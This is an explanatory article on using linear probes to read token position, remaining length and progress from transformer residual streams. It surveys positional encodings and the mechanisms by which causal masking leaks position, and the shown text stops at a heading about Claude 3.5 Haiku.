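# Reading sequence position and progress from transformer residual streams with linear probes

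## What position, progress and linear probes are

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece. To write an answer, the software picks a next piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. On every run, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. Researchers test whether they can use these activations to estimate how many pieces have gone by, how many are still to come, or what share of the whole sequence is complete. They usually do this with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations. They fit its weights on some texts and check its predictions on others.

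### Inside a transformer

The transformer is a model design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. It processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) from a learned table. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so whatever is in the vector stays there unless a later layer subtracts it.

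Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every token has its own stream, and h_t is the stream at token t. It holds a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer consists of attention and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information between tokens. It computes three shorter vectors from each token's stream, a query, a key and a value. To get a score, it multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token whose query was used then receives the weighted sum of the values. For example,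 if the weights on two tokens are 0.9 and 0.1, it receives 0.9 times the first token's value plus 0.1 times the second's.

A model that writes from left to right must also prevent each token from drawing on later ones. Vaswani and colleagues do this with a causal mask, which sets every score for a later token to minus infinity so that its weight is zero. As a result, two texts that begin with the same t tokens have the same h_t, whatever comes afterwards.

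### How a model gets token order

The product of a query and a key does not, by itself, depend on token order. Without a mask, shuffling the other tokens leaves the sum that each token receives from attention unchanged. Designers therefore usually supply order separately, through a positional encoding. The main kinds of encoding differ in where they enter the computation.

The older position encodings add a vector to each embedding before the first layer. With learned encodings, training produces one vector for each position, so a model with 1,024 of them has no vector for token 1,025. Sinusoidal encodings come from a formula in which coordinates 2i and 2i+1 of the vector are sin(t/10000^(2i/d)) and cos(t/10000^(2i/d)), where t is the position and d is the vector's length. The waves repeat after about 6 tokens in the first pair of coordinates and more slowly in later pairs, up to nearly 63,000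 tokens. Vaswani and colleagues tried both kinds and got nearly identical translation quality. With either kind, the residual stream contains position from the start by design.

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary encoding, or RoPE, in *RoFormer*. It rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles that grow with the token's position, and leaves the embeddings unchanged. Rotating two vectors by the same angle does not change their dot product, so position affects the attention score only through the difference between the angles, which depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes RoPE as the predominant method, and *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers. Anyone who probes a current model will therefore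 most likely be working with RoPE.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) introduced in *Train Short, Test Long*, is simpler. It subtracts from each attention score a penalty equal to the distance between the two tokens times a fixed slope. With a slope of 1/2, the score for a token ten places back falls by 5. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own slope. In a model with eight heads per layer, the slopes range from 1/2 down to 1/256.

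RoPE and ALiBi both change the attention scores and leave the values untouched. Press and colleagues conclude that the layer outputs of a rotary model contain "no explicit position information". The outputs may still carry position implicitly, because the scores affect what each layer adds to the residual stream. The design alone is not enough to tell whether the residual stream of a RoPE or ALiBi model carries the token count in a usable form, so this has to be measured.

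A designer can also supply no positional encoding, an option known as NoPE. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with and without positional encodings on part of the Pile, a large English text collection. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, was 13.10 without an encoding, 13.05 with learned encodings and 12.51 with ALiBi. The model without an encoding did almost as well as the one with learned encodings, and Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask makes up for the missing encoding.

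### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Let T be the length of a sequence in tokens. The position index t is the number of tokens up to and including the current one. The remaining count is T − t, and the progress fraction is t/T. For example, the sentence "The cat sat on the mat and fell asleep." has T = 10 if each word and the full stop count as one token each.

| Token | Position index t | Remaining count T − t | Progress fraction t/T |
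|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| cat | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| sat | 3 | 7 | 0.3 |
| on | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| the | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| mat | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| and | 7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| fell | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| asleep | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| . | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

Within this one sentence, any one of the last three columns determines the other two. The same is true across any collection of texts of equal length, so a probe fitted on such a collection could be tracking any of the three.

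When text lengths vary, the position index no longer determines the remaining count or the progress fraction. Suppose the text had been "The cat sat on the mat." with T = 7. At "on" the position index is still 4, but the remaining count has dropped from 6 to 3 and the progress fraction has risen from 0.4 to about 0.57. The two texts are the same up to "on", so the causal mask makes h_4 identical in both, and a probe must give the same output for both. If the two endings are equally likely, a probe's average error on the remaining count is at least 1.5 tokens, which it achieves with any answer from 3 to 6. A probe could in principle recover the position index exactly, because it depends only on the tokens so far, but can at best forecast the other two quantities, which depend on text that does not exist yet.

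In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) study how many tokens remain in a model's response. They note that the response's length, T, changes when the same model answers the same prompt again, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A predictor that has only the prompt can therefore estimate a typical length, but not the length of a particular response.

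In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) study reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before an answer. Because the final length of a trace is uncertain while the model is writing it, they define progress after k tokens as k/(k + r), where r is the expected number of tokens remaining. This expectation can't be obtained in practice, so they label each token with k/m, where m is the trace's actual length.

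### Linear probes and their scores

A one-dimensional probe computes a single number from the stream:

prediction = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h is the residual-stream vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. For example, if h = (2, −1, 3), w = (1, 0, 2) and b = −1, the prediction is 2 + 0 + 6 − 1 = 7. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the predictions come close to the true values on a set of texts. The model's own weights don't change. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the prediction changes only when h changes along that direction.

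The constant b also absorbs some differences in how papers count tokens. For example, Haviv and colleagues number positions from 0, and Merzouk and colleagues count the end-of-response marker as part of T. Either choice shifts every target by one, which does not affect how well a linear probe can fit a token count.

A linear probe may have several outputs, each with its own weights. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues divide the progress fraction into ten equal bins, fit one weighted sum per bin and choose the bin with the highest result. Haviv and colleagues use a nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network that sets negative numbers to zero between the layers, to choose among 1,024 positions. Its success shows that the activations contain position in some form, but does not show that a weighted sum could find it.

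The term goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of image-recognition networks, and compared these probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without influencing the network. On one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer in their table. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces the practice slightly further back, to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and other properties from word vectors.

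The ResNet-50 result looks paradoxical at first, since a deeper layer of such a network cannot contain more information about the image than the layers that feed it. Alain and Bengio's answer is that the layers put the information into a more convenient form, and convenience of form is what a linear probe measures. (In a transformer there is a second possibility. The stream of a single token can also gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from earlier tokens.)

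Three scores are in common use. Write y for the true value and ŷ for the prediction.

- R² is 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the mean of the true values. It is the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, and it turns negative when they do worse than ȳ would.
- MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average of |y − ŷ|. For t and T − t its unit is the token.
- The Pearson correlation is the covariance of y and ŷ divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, whatever that line's slope and height.

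These metrics can disagree badly. Suppose a probe for t always outputs twice the right answer on the ten-token sentence. Its correlation is 1, but its MAE is 5.5 tokens and its R² is about −3.7, so reporting only the correlation would hide the error.

### What "linearly readable" claims

A quantity is linearly readable from the residual stream if one fixed weighted sum recovers it on sequences not used to fit that sum. Linear readability is a matter of degree, and the scores above measure it.

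There are two reasons to restrict a probe to a weighted sum. First, Elhage and colleagues describe transformer layers as reading from the stream through linear maps, apart from a rescaling step, so every later layer can easily use a quantity that lies along one direction. Second, a more flexible probe might compute the quantity itself from other information in the stream, and the experimenter would then wrongly credit the model with that computation. Linearity reduces this second problem but doesn't remove it, because a sum over thousands of coordinates can pool many weak cues. Merzouk and colleagues' claim that a single linear layer "cannot compute its target from weak features" therefore seems too strong.

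The claim does not establish that the model uses the quantity. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing. The experimenter fits the probe after the model has been trained, and a good score shows a correlation between activations and target that may play no part in the model's predictions. Alain and Bengio report a related result from a small network for handwritten digits. Before training, when the weights were random, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers, so a probe can succeed using features that no training has shaped.

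### Why researchers ask

Some of the interest is practical. A reasoning model may work for a long time before it answers, and Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues want to show users a progress bar, which requires estimating the progress fraction while the trace is still growing. Operators of language models, whose servers process many requests together, can use estimates of the remaining count to decide which requests to group and which to start next. Merzouk and colleagues cite several earlier systems that predict response length for this purpose, using nonlinear predictors. They are also interested in the remaining count because, if it is readable, it might help show whether a model has settled on a course of action before it writes the response.

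Another reason to probe for t is that models can fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Press and colleagues trained a model with sinusoidal encodings on sequences of 512 tokens and then gave it longer ones. Its predictions kept improving for about 20 extra tokens, held steady up to about 50 and then got worse. With RoPE, predictions kept improving for about 200 extra tokens. Researchers can use a probe for t to check whether the position signal inside a model breaks down at the same length as its predictions.

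Position can also confound probes for other properties, because many properties of a text vary with token position. Conclusions usually come late, for example, so a probe for whether the model has reached its conclusion could score well by tracking only the position t. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their progress probes may partly reflect token position and typical trace length rather than progress in the reasoning.

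## How position information gets into the residual stream

Some models add a position vector to the input. In the others, position information has to come from attention. The causal mask lets token t attend only to tokens 1 through t, and the number of tokens it can attend to affects what it receives. Both mechanisms can operate in the same model, but they give a linear probe very different signals.

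### Vectors added at the input

With learned or sinusoidal encodings, the stream before the first layer is h_t = e_t + p_t, where e_t is the token's embedding and p_t is the vector for position t. A one-dimensional probe outputs w·e_t + w·p_t + b. It predicts t well if w·p_t rises steadily with t while w·e_t varies little from token to token.

Sinusoidal encodings nearly guarantee a coordinate that rises steadily with position. The sine coordinate of the slowest wave is about sin(t/10,000) at position t, which is nearly t/10,000 when t is small. Over the first 1,000 tokens, it rises almost linearly from 0 to about 0.1. Each token adds only 0.0001, so differences between token embeddings can easily obscure the rise, and a fitted probe does better by combining several of the slower waves.

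Learned encodings follow no formula, so their vectors need not fall in order along a line. But if there are no more positions than coordinates, and no position vector is a weighted sum of the others, then some weight vector w gives w·p_t = t at every position. This holds even for randomly arranged vectors, so a good probe score at the input of such a model does not show that training put the positions in order. An exact fit may also need large weights, which amplify the differences between embeddings.

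### An average that includes a start token

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model without positional encoding can still compute the position t in its first layer. The proof gives explicit weights that do this. They use three coordinates of the residual stream and require a start token, a special marker that comes before the text in every sequence.

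1. The first coordinate of every embedding is 1. The second is 1 for the start token and 0 for all other tokens. The third is 0 for all of them.
2. The keys of one attention head copy only the first coordinate, so all keys are identical. At token t the head computes t equal scores, and softmax turns them into t weights of 1/t each.
3. The values copy only the second coordinate, so the start token's value is 1 and every other value is 0. The weighted sum is therefore 1/t.
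4. The head writes this number into the third coordinate, and the feed-forward part converts 1/t into t.

For the sequence "start token, The, cat, sat", the head writes 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. Once t is in the stream, later layers can also compute distances between tokens. If the query at token t contributes −t to the score and the key at token i contributes i, the score includes the term i − t.

The special embeddings make the proof simple, but the effect is more general. Suppose a head attends evenly to all t tokens, the start token has the value v_start, and the other values average μ over many texts. The head's average output at token t is then

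(v_start + (t − 1)μ)/t = μ + (v_start − μ)/t

So a 1/t signal appears along the direction v_start − μ whenever the start token's value differs from the average of the rest.

A linear probe whose only input is 1/t predicts position poorly on long sequences. Fitting a straight line from 1/t to t gives an R² of 0.65 over positions 1 to 10, 0.23 over positions 1 to 100, and about 0.06 over positions 1 to 1,000. The best line for 1,000 positions predicts position 340 at token 10, 496 at token 100 and 512 at token 1,000. Nearly all of the change in 1/t happens at the start of the sequence. From one token to the next, 1/t falls by 0.009 at t = 10 and by 0.000001 at t = 1,000.

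The feed-forward part therefore has to recover t. Kazemnejad and colleagues show that it can if it is wide enough, but at t = 1,000 it must turn a difference of one millionth into a difference of 1. Rounding alone could prevent this. Near 0.001, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only values about 0.0000076 apart, so seven or eight consecutive positions would get the same number. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show whether training finds them.

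There is some evidence that models without positional encodings often don't convert the 1/t signal from the causal mask into a clean count of position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) compares models trained on data with strong positional biases. Those with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE learned biases at both ends of the sequence, while a model with a causal mask and no encoding learned only a bias at the beginning. The paper concludes that the mask favours early tokens but does not by itself act as a positional encoding. We would expect this result if the model had not converted the 1/t signal, which is strong at the start of the sequence and almost flat later.

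*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) examines position mean vectors, which are the average residual stream at each position over many texts, minus the overall average. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens have clearly distinct vectors, and the later ones resemble each other. Several layers later, the vectors are distinct at every position. According to the paper, the first few tokens acquire position information first, and later layers spread it to the rest.

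### Variance that shrinks along the sequence

Attention outputs carry information about the position t even without a start token. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a model with random weights and random input vectors.

The sum of t independent numbers, each with mean zero and variance s², has variance t·s². Dividing the sum by t divides its variance by t², so the average has variance s²/t. An average over many tokens therefore tends to be closer to zero than an average over few.

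In the untrained model, the weights are random numbers with standard deviation σ = 0.02 and the stream has d = 768 coordinates. Before attention, layer normalisation shifts and rescales each token's vector so that its coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1. Each coordinate of a value is then a sum of 768 products, with variance dσ². Attention averages the values over t tokens, which divides the variance by t. Another random matrix then multiplies it by dσ² again, giving d²σ⁴/t, or about 0.094/t. The standard deviation is therefore 0.31 at token 1, 0.03 at token 100 and 0.014 at token 512.

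This derivation assumes nearly even attention, which holds in the random model because the scores have a variance of only 0.0079. When Chi and colleagues used larger weights, the simulated variance no longer matched the formula but still fell with position.

The signal survives the next layer normalisation, which gives all vectors the same variance, because the stream also contains the token's own embedding, whose variance does not depend on t. With the numbers above, the embedding accounts for 0.4% of the stream's variance at token 1, 30% at token 100 and 68% at token 512. Rescaling the whole vector leaves these proportions unchanged, so a later layer can still use them.

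Chi and colleagues then tested whether a probe can find position in such a model. They froze the random weights, fed in sequences of 512 random vectors, and trained a two-layer nonlinear network to predict each token's position. Always guessing the middle would give a mean absolute error of 128 tokens. The probe extracted position from the untrained model, and its error was lower when the model had more layers. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful comparison for a position probe.

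A linear probe would not be able to recover position from the attention output in this setting. For any weights w, the probe's output has mean zero at every position, so its covariance with the position t is zero. Its best prediction is the average position for every token, which gives an R² of 0. The attention outputs at early and late tokens have the same mean and differ only in how widely they scatter around it.

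Before a linear probe can use this scatter, a nonlinear layer has to convert it into a shift in the mean, such as a feed-forward layer that sets negative values to zero. If a normally distributed number has mean zero and standard deviation s, setting its negative values to zero raises its mean to about 0.4s. Since s falls as 1/√t, so does the new mean. Even without noise, a linear fit predicting t from 1/√t has an R² of only 0.32 over 1,000 tokens, so further layers would have to make the signal closer to linear in t.

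Noise also limits how accurate any probe can be here. The squared length of a vector with 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates typically varies by about 5% around its mean, so an estimate of t from that length would typically be off by about 5 tokens at t = 100 and 26 tokens at t = 512. Chi and colleagues point out that the variance levels off at later tokens, and they use this to explain why Haviv and colleagues' probes predicted late positions less accurately.

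The random model is a special case because real tokens repeat and training changes the weights. To see how much of the theoretical pattern remains after training, Chi and colleagues trained a model without positional encodings on web text. In its lowest layer, attention remained nearly even and the variance fell with position much as in theory. Higher layers departed from this pattern, and the researchers suggest that these layers rely more on meaning than on position.

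### Similar vectors for nearby tokens

Averaging also makes neighbouring tokens similar. Token 11 averages the same ten values as token 10 plus one more, while token 100 averages those ten plus ninety more. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) propose in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* that models could recover token order from this similarity.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and the value vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, as random vectors with many coordinates nearly are. Then the attention outputs at tokens s and t, with s before t, have a cosine similarity of √(s/t). Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 when they point the same way. Here it is 0.95 for tokens 10 and 11,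 0.71 for 10 and 20, and 0.32 for 10 and 100.

Zuo and colleagues measured the effect with an adjacency score. For each token, they compared pairs of earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one was also more similar to it. Random vectors score about 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. They trained six-layer models without positional encodings on four tasks that depend on order, such as reversing a string of digits. Before training, the scores were 0.47 to 0.49 for the embeddings and 0.97 to 0.99 after the first layer. After training, the scores were 0.80 to 0.95 after the first layer and 0.76 to 0.85 after the last.

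Two further tests support the averaging explanation. The pattern did not appear in models without a causal mask. It also mostly disappeared when Zuo and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.02 to 0.2, which makes attention uneven. In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that the causal mask can induce position-dependent attention even without learned weights, and find that this attention tends to favour nearby tokens. This would happen if nearby tokens have similar vectors, since similar vectors have larger dot products.

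In trained models, similarity tracks token order better than variance does. After the second layer of the digit-reversal model, the adjacency score was 0.98 for similarity, while the same test gave 0.61 for variance. Zuo and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes to predict position in sequences of 32 tokens. In almost every layer, a probe that received a token's cosine similarity to the last token did better than probes that received the token's variance or its whole vector.

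This is of limited help to a linear probe on h_t, because the probe takes one token's vector at a time and cannot compare it with those of neighbouring tokens. The probe's weights w could serve as a fixed comparison vector, but the similarity within a text comes from that text's own tokens, which differ from text to text. The exception is an opening that all texts share, such as a start token or a fixed prompt. A probe can use the direction of that opening, but the signal along it is again 1/t.

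In untrained models, the probe that received the whole vector did worst, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that such models hold no fixed information about absolute position. This conflicts with the result of Chi and colleagues, who also probed whole vectors of untrained models. The results may differ because Zuo and colleagues trained their probe on 1,600 samples and tested it on digits it had never seen, whereas Chi and colleagues trained on 160,000 random sequences. A probe needs many examples to learn to measure a vector's spread regardless of its direction. Both results are compatible with position being present but hard to extract.

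### Models with RoPE or ALiBi

RoPE and ALiBi make attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. In combination with a start token, distance gives position, because token t is always t − 1 places away from the start. Let f(k) be a head's score for a token k places back, ignoring differences in content. The weight that token t gives to the start token is then

exp(f(t − 1)) / Z_t, where Z_t = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(t − 1))

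Both parts depend on t. If f is constant, the weight is 1/t as before. If f falls with distance, Z_t approaches a limit at a rate that depends on the head. With an ALiBi slope of 1/2, Z_t reaches 99% of its limit by token 10, but with a slope of 1/256 it reaches only 98% by token 1,000. Heads with gentler slopes can therefore carry information about position much further into the text.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for absolute position information in trained RoPE models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They predicted attention scores from the distance between tokens, then measured how much R² improved when they added the tokens' absolute positions. A RoPE score depends only on the two tokens' residual streams and the distance between the tokens, so an improvement means that the streams vary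 with position.

They found an improvement in all three families, concentrated at the start. In Llama-3.2-3B, the improvement was 0.296 for the first 5 tokens, 0.032 for tokens 13 to 25, and 0.003 for tokens 201 to 256. In the smaller Llama model they tried, random tokens gave nearly the same average as Wikipedia text, so the signal does not come from how articles usually begin.

Much of it comes from the causal mask. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from the trained models, the average improvement fell to between 9% and 35% of its original size. This split is approximate because the models were trained with the mask in place. The first token also matters. It can attend only to itself, so its stream is identical in every text that opens with the same start token, and in Llama and Mistral its vector is about 14 times as long as those of later tokens. With the mask removed, replacing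 the start token's embedding in Llama-3.2-3B cut the remaining improvement at the first 5 tokens by 40%.

A single linear direction seems to account for little of this. Ruscio and colleagues found the direction in Llama-3.2-1B's residual stream that best predicts position and removed it. This reduced the improvement by 3%, while switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%. A one-dimensional probe on such a model may find a usable direction, but position also affects attention through many other directions.

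### Sliding windows and layers without an encoding

Many recent models use different kinds of attention in different layers. In sliding-window layers, a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. With a window of 128, every token from the 128th on averages over 128 tokens, so the 1/t signal within a single such layer stops changing, and later tokens can no longer attend to the start token. Position information can still travel further by passing through several layers. Some models, including Command R7B and SmolLM3, leave out RoPE in a quarter of their layers.

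In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared three designs, each with 665 million parameters, 30 layers and the same training settings.

- The RoPE model used full attention and RoPE in every layer.
- The SWA RoPE model alternated full attention with windows of 128 tokens, and used RoPE in every layer.
- The SWA NoPE model had the same alternation, but used RoPE only in the window layers.

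Each model had two checkpoints, one trained on texts of up to 16K (about 16,000) tokens and one trained further at 32K. The prompts listed 20 objects in boxes, in the form "the hat is in Box B". Enouen and Galhotra fitted a linear probe on 1,000 prompts to predict each object's place in the list from the residual stream entering layer 15 at its box letter. The probe had one output for each of the 20 places, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. They tested it on 1,000 other prompts.

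As a control, a second probe predicted which of 82 objects was in the box. The objects appeared in random order, so their identity gave no information about position. If a design had made the residual stream harder to read in general, both probes would have done worse.

| Model | List place, 16K | List place, 32K | Object (control), 16K | Object (control), 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 94.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
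| SWA RoPE | 91.6% | 92.7% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| SWA NoPE | 82.7% | 83.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Adding attention windows lowered the position probe's score by 2 to 3 percentage points. Also removing RoPE from the full-attention layers lowered it by about 9 more, while the control score hardly changed. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the window layers have order information but attend to only part of the text, whereas the full-attention layers attend to all of it but must infer the order. They predict that smaller windows would make the drop larger, but have not tested this.

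The models' behaviour changed in the same direction. Enouen and Galhotra asked each model which box held an object and replaced its layer-15 residual stream at the last token with the one from a different prompt. At the 16K stage, the RoPE model named the box at the other prompt's list position in 17.6% of cases, and the SWA NoPE model did so in 10.0%.

These accuracies do not show that a one-dimensional probe for t would do as well. A probe with 20 outputs can separate 20 places even if they do not lie in order along one direction. The list items also have nearly the same length, so the probe could be using either a count of tokens or a count of boxes. The 16K and 32K figures describe the training texts, not the prompts. At about seven tokens per item, the whole list is roughly 140 tokens long, only slightly more than one window.

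## The shape of the position signal and what one direction can read

A one-dimensional probe reads the residual stream along a single direction, so its score depends on how the model arranges positions in the stream. If positions lie in order along a straight line, one direction can read them all. If they lie along a curve, the score depends on the curve's shape, and is almost perfect for a half circle but rather poor for a full circle.

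### Separating position from content

To look at the arrangement itself, Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split every activation into four parts. Take C texts of T tokens each, and write h_{c,t} for the stream at token t of text c in some fixed layer. Then

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

- μ is the average of h over all texts and all positions.
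- pos_t is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. This is the position mean vector.
- ctx_c is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. It mostly reflects the topic.
- resid_{c,t} is the remainder, which includes information about the particular token.

For example, suppose one coordinate of the stream is 1, 2, 6 at the three tokens in one text and 3, 6, 6 at the three tokens in another. The overall mean is 4. The position means are 2, 4 and 6, so the position part is −2, 0, 2. The text means are 3 and 5, so the context part is −1 for the first text and +1 for the second. The remainders are 0, −1, 1 for the first text and 0, 1, −1 for the second.

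At each position, the context parts and the remainders average to zero across texts. The output of a probe with weights w is

w·μ + w·pos_t + w·ctx_c + w·resid_{c,t} + b

and only the term w·pos_t is correlated with t. The other terms either stay constant or add noise. In texts of equal length, a linear probe for the position index therefore can't score a higher R² than w·pos_t would score without the noise.

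This limit matters only if the probe can use just a few directions. When there are more coordinates than positions, some w will usually fit t exactly on the position mean vectors, as with learned encodings at the input. But that w may have large weights, which amplify the noise. In practice, a probe depends on the few directions in which the position mean vectors differ most.

### What the position part looks like

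Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to four pretrained models, using 6,400 sequences for the averages below. They left out the first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the measurements. These are the results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, averaged over layers:

| Model | Positional encoding | Estimated rank | Relative norm | Overlap with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
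| BERT (2018) | Learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM (2022) | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The rank is the number of directions in which the position mean vectors differ by more than noise. Across all models and datasets, including a small model trained on Shakespeare, it averaged between about 8 and 13, although the streams have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The vectors change smoothly from one position to the next, and a two-dimensional plot often shows a spiral. Song and Zhong prove that this smoothness explains the low rank, because a few low-frequency waves can approximate a smooth curve. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies account for 95% of the pattern of similarities between position vectors, and the ten lowest for 99.7%.

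The shape depends on the training data but not much on what the text says. When Song and Zhong gave BLOOM random tokens, the rank was still about 10. In a small model that they trained only to add numbers, the position vectors changed abruptly, and the ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of the pattern.

The overlap column gives the cosine similarity between position and context vectors, for which Song and Zhong put the random baseline at about 0.1. Their conclusion that position and context are nearly orthogonal is convincing for BERT and GPT-2, but BLOOM and Llama 2 are above the baseline, and Llama 2 reaches 0.32 on Wikipedia text. In these two models, the topic may add more noise to a probe's estimate of position.

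The relative norm compares the size of the position part along its strongest direction with the size of the whole stream, after subtracting μ, along its own. It varies far more than the rank. In Llama 2 it is 0.07 on Wikipedia text and 0.21 on computer code. In GPT-2 it falls from 1.00 at the input to 0.98 halfway through the model and 0.08 after the last layer. Song and Zhong excluded that last value from their averages and suggest that the model no longer needs position there.

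A probe can score well even when position has a low relative norm. Suppose position has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, while content has a standard deviation of 0.1 along that direction and 100 elsewhere. Position is then a tiny part of the stream, but a probe along that direction can reach an R² of 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The probe needs a direction along which content varies little, and the relative norm does not measure whether one exists.

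All four models are old, and later studies of newer models have mostly measured other things. Ruscio and colleagues, for example, measured how position affects attention scores in newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The closest follow-up is *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, which uses nearly the same decomposition on versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

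One TinyLlama version had no positional encoding and attention windows of 512 tokens. With each layer after the first, about 512 more tokens acquired distinct position vectors, while all later tokens had practically the same vector. No direction can separate positions whose mean vectors are the same, so a linear probe on an early layer of such a model would fail for most of a long text.

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports probes for t/512 on versions of NeoBERT, an encoder, meaning that its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. With absolute position encodings, R² was 0.99 in the first two layers listed. With RoPE, it was never above 0.32. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the position signal in RoPE models comes from the causal mask, which encoders lack, so we should not expect equally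 low scores from a RoPE model that generates text from left to right.

### How well a straight line fits a wave

Since the position vectors form smooth curves, it helps to know what a linear probe would score on simple curves without any noise. Let u be the position divided by the fitted length, so that u runs evenly from 0 to 1. The best straight-line fit from a single number x to u has an R² equal to their squared correlation:

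R² = Cov(u, x)² / (Var(u) · Var(x))

The variance of u is 1/12.

Suppose first that the model encodes position as x = cos(πu), which falls from 1 at the start to −1 at the end. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/2. Integrating by parts gives the covariance:

Cov(u, x) = ∫₀¹ u cos(πu) du = −2/π²

R² = (4/π⁴) / (1/12 · 1/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.985

The result stays the same if the model also encodes sin(πu), so that the positions form a half circle. The sine rises and then falls symmetrically, so it is uncorrelated with both u and the cosine, and the best probe gives it zero weight. An R² of 0.985 is therefore compatible with a code that bends through 180 degrees.

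The errors that remain have a pattern. The fitted line is û = 0.5 − 0.405 cos(πu). On texts of 1,000 tokens, its mean absolute error is about 29 tokens, compared with 250 for always guessing the middle. At the start it predicts about token 95, and at the end about token 905. The cosine also changes very slowly near the ends. It changes by 0.0005 over the first ten tokens and by 0.031 over ten tokens in the middle, so a small amount of noise would make neighbouring positions near the ends indistinguishable. (Past u = 1 the cosine turns back, and the predictions would start to fall.)

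Now suppose the positions form one full circle, with coordinates cos(2πu) and sin(2πu). Both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1/2, and they are uncorrelated with each other. The cosine is also uncorrelated with u, since it takes the same values in the second half of the text as in the first, in reverse order. So only the sine is useful:

Cov(u, sin(2πu)) = ∫₀¹ u sin(2πu) du = −1/(2π)

R² = (1/(4π²)) / (1/12 · 1/2) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

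The first and last positions are at the same point on the circle, so any linear probe must give them the same prediction. The best linear probe predicts 500 for both, 182 for token 250 and 818 for token 750. Except where the ends meet, the exact position can still be recovered by computing the angle from both coordinates. A linear probe can therefore get a mediocre score even when the position is encoded very well.

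Real position vectors combine several waves, and a linear probe can use them together. A circle that goes round k times over the sequence contributes 6/(π²k²) to R², so adding a circle that goes round twice to one that goes round once raises R² from 0.61 to 0.76. Adding cos(3πu) to cos(πu) raises it from 0.985 to 0.998. The probe still reads a single direction, but that direction combines several curved components. A high R² shows that some combination of these components rises steadily with position, but the positions themselves may or may not lie on a line.

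### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

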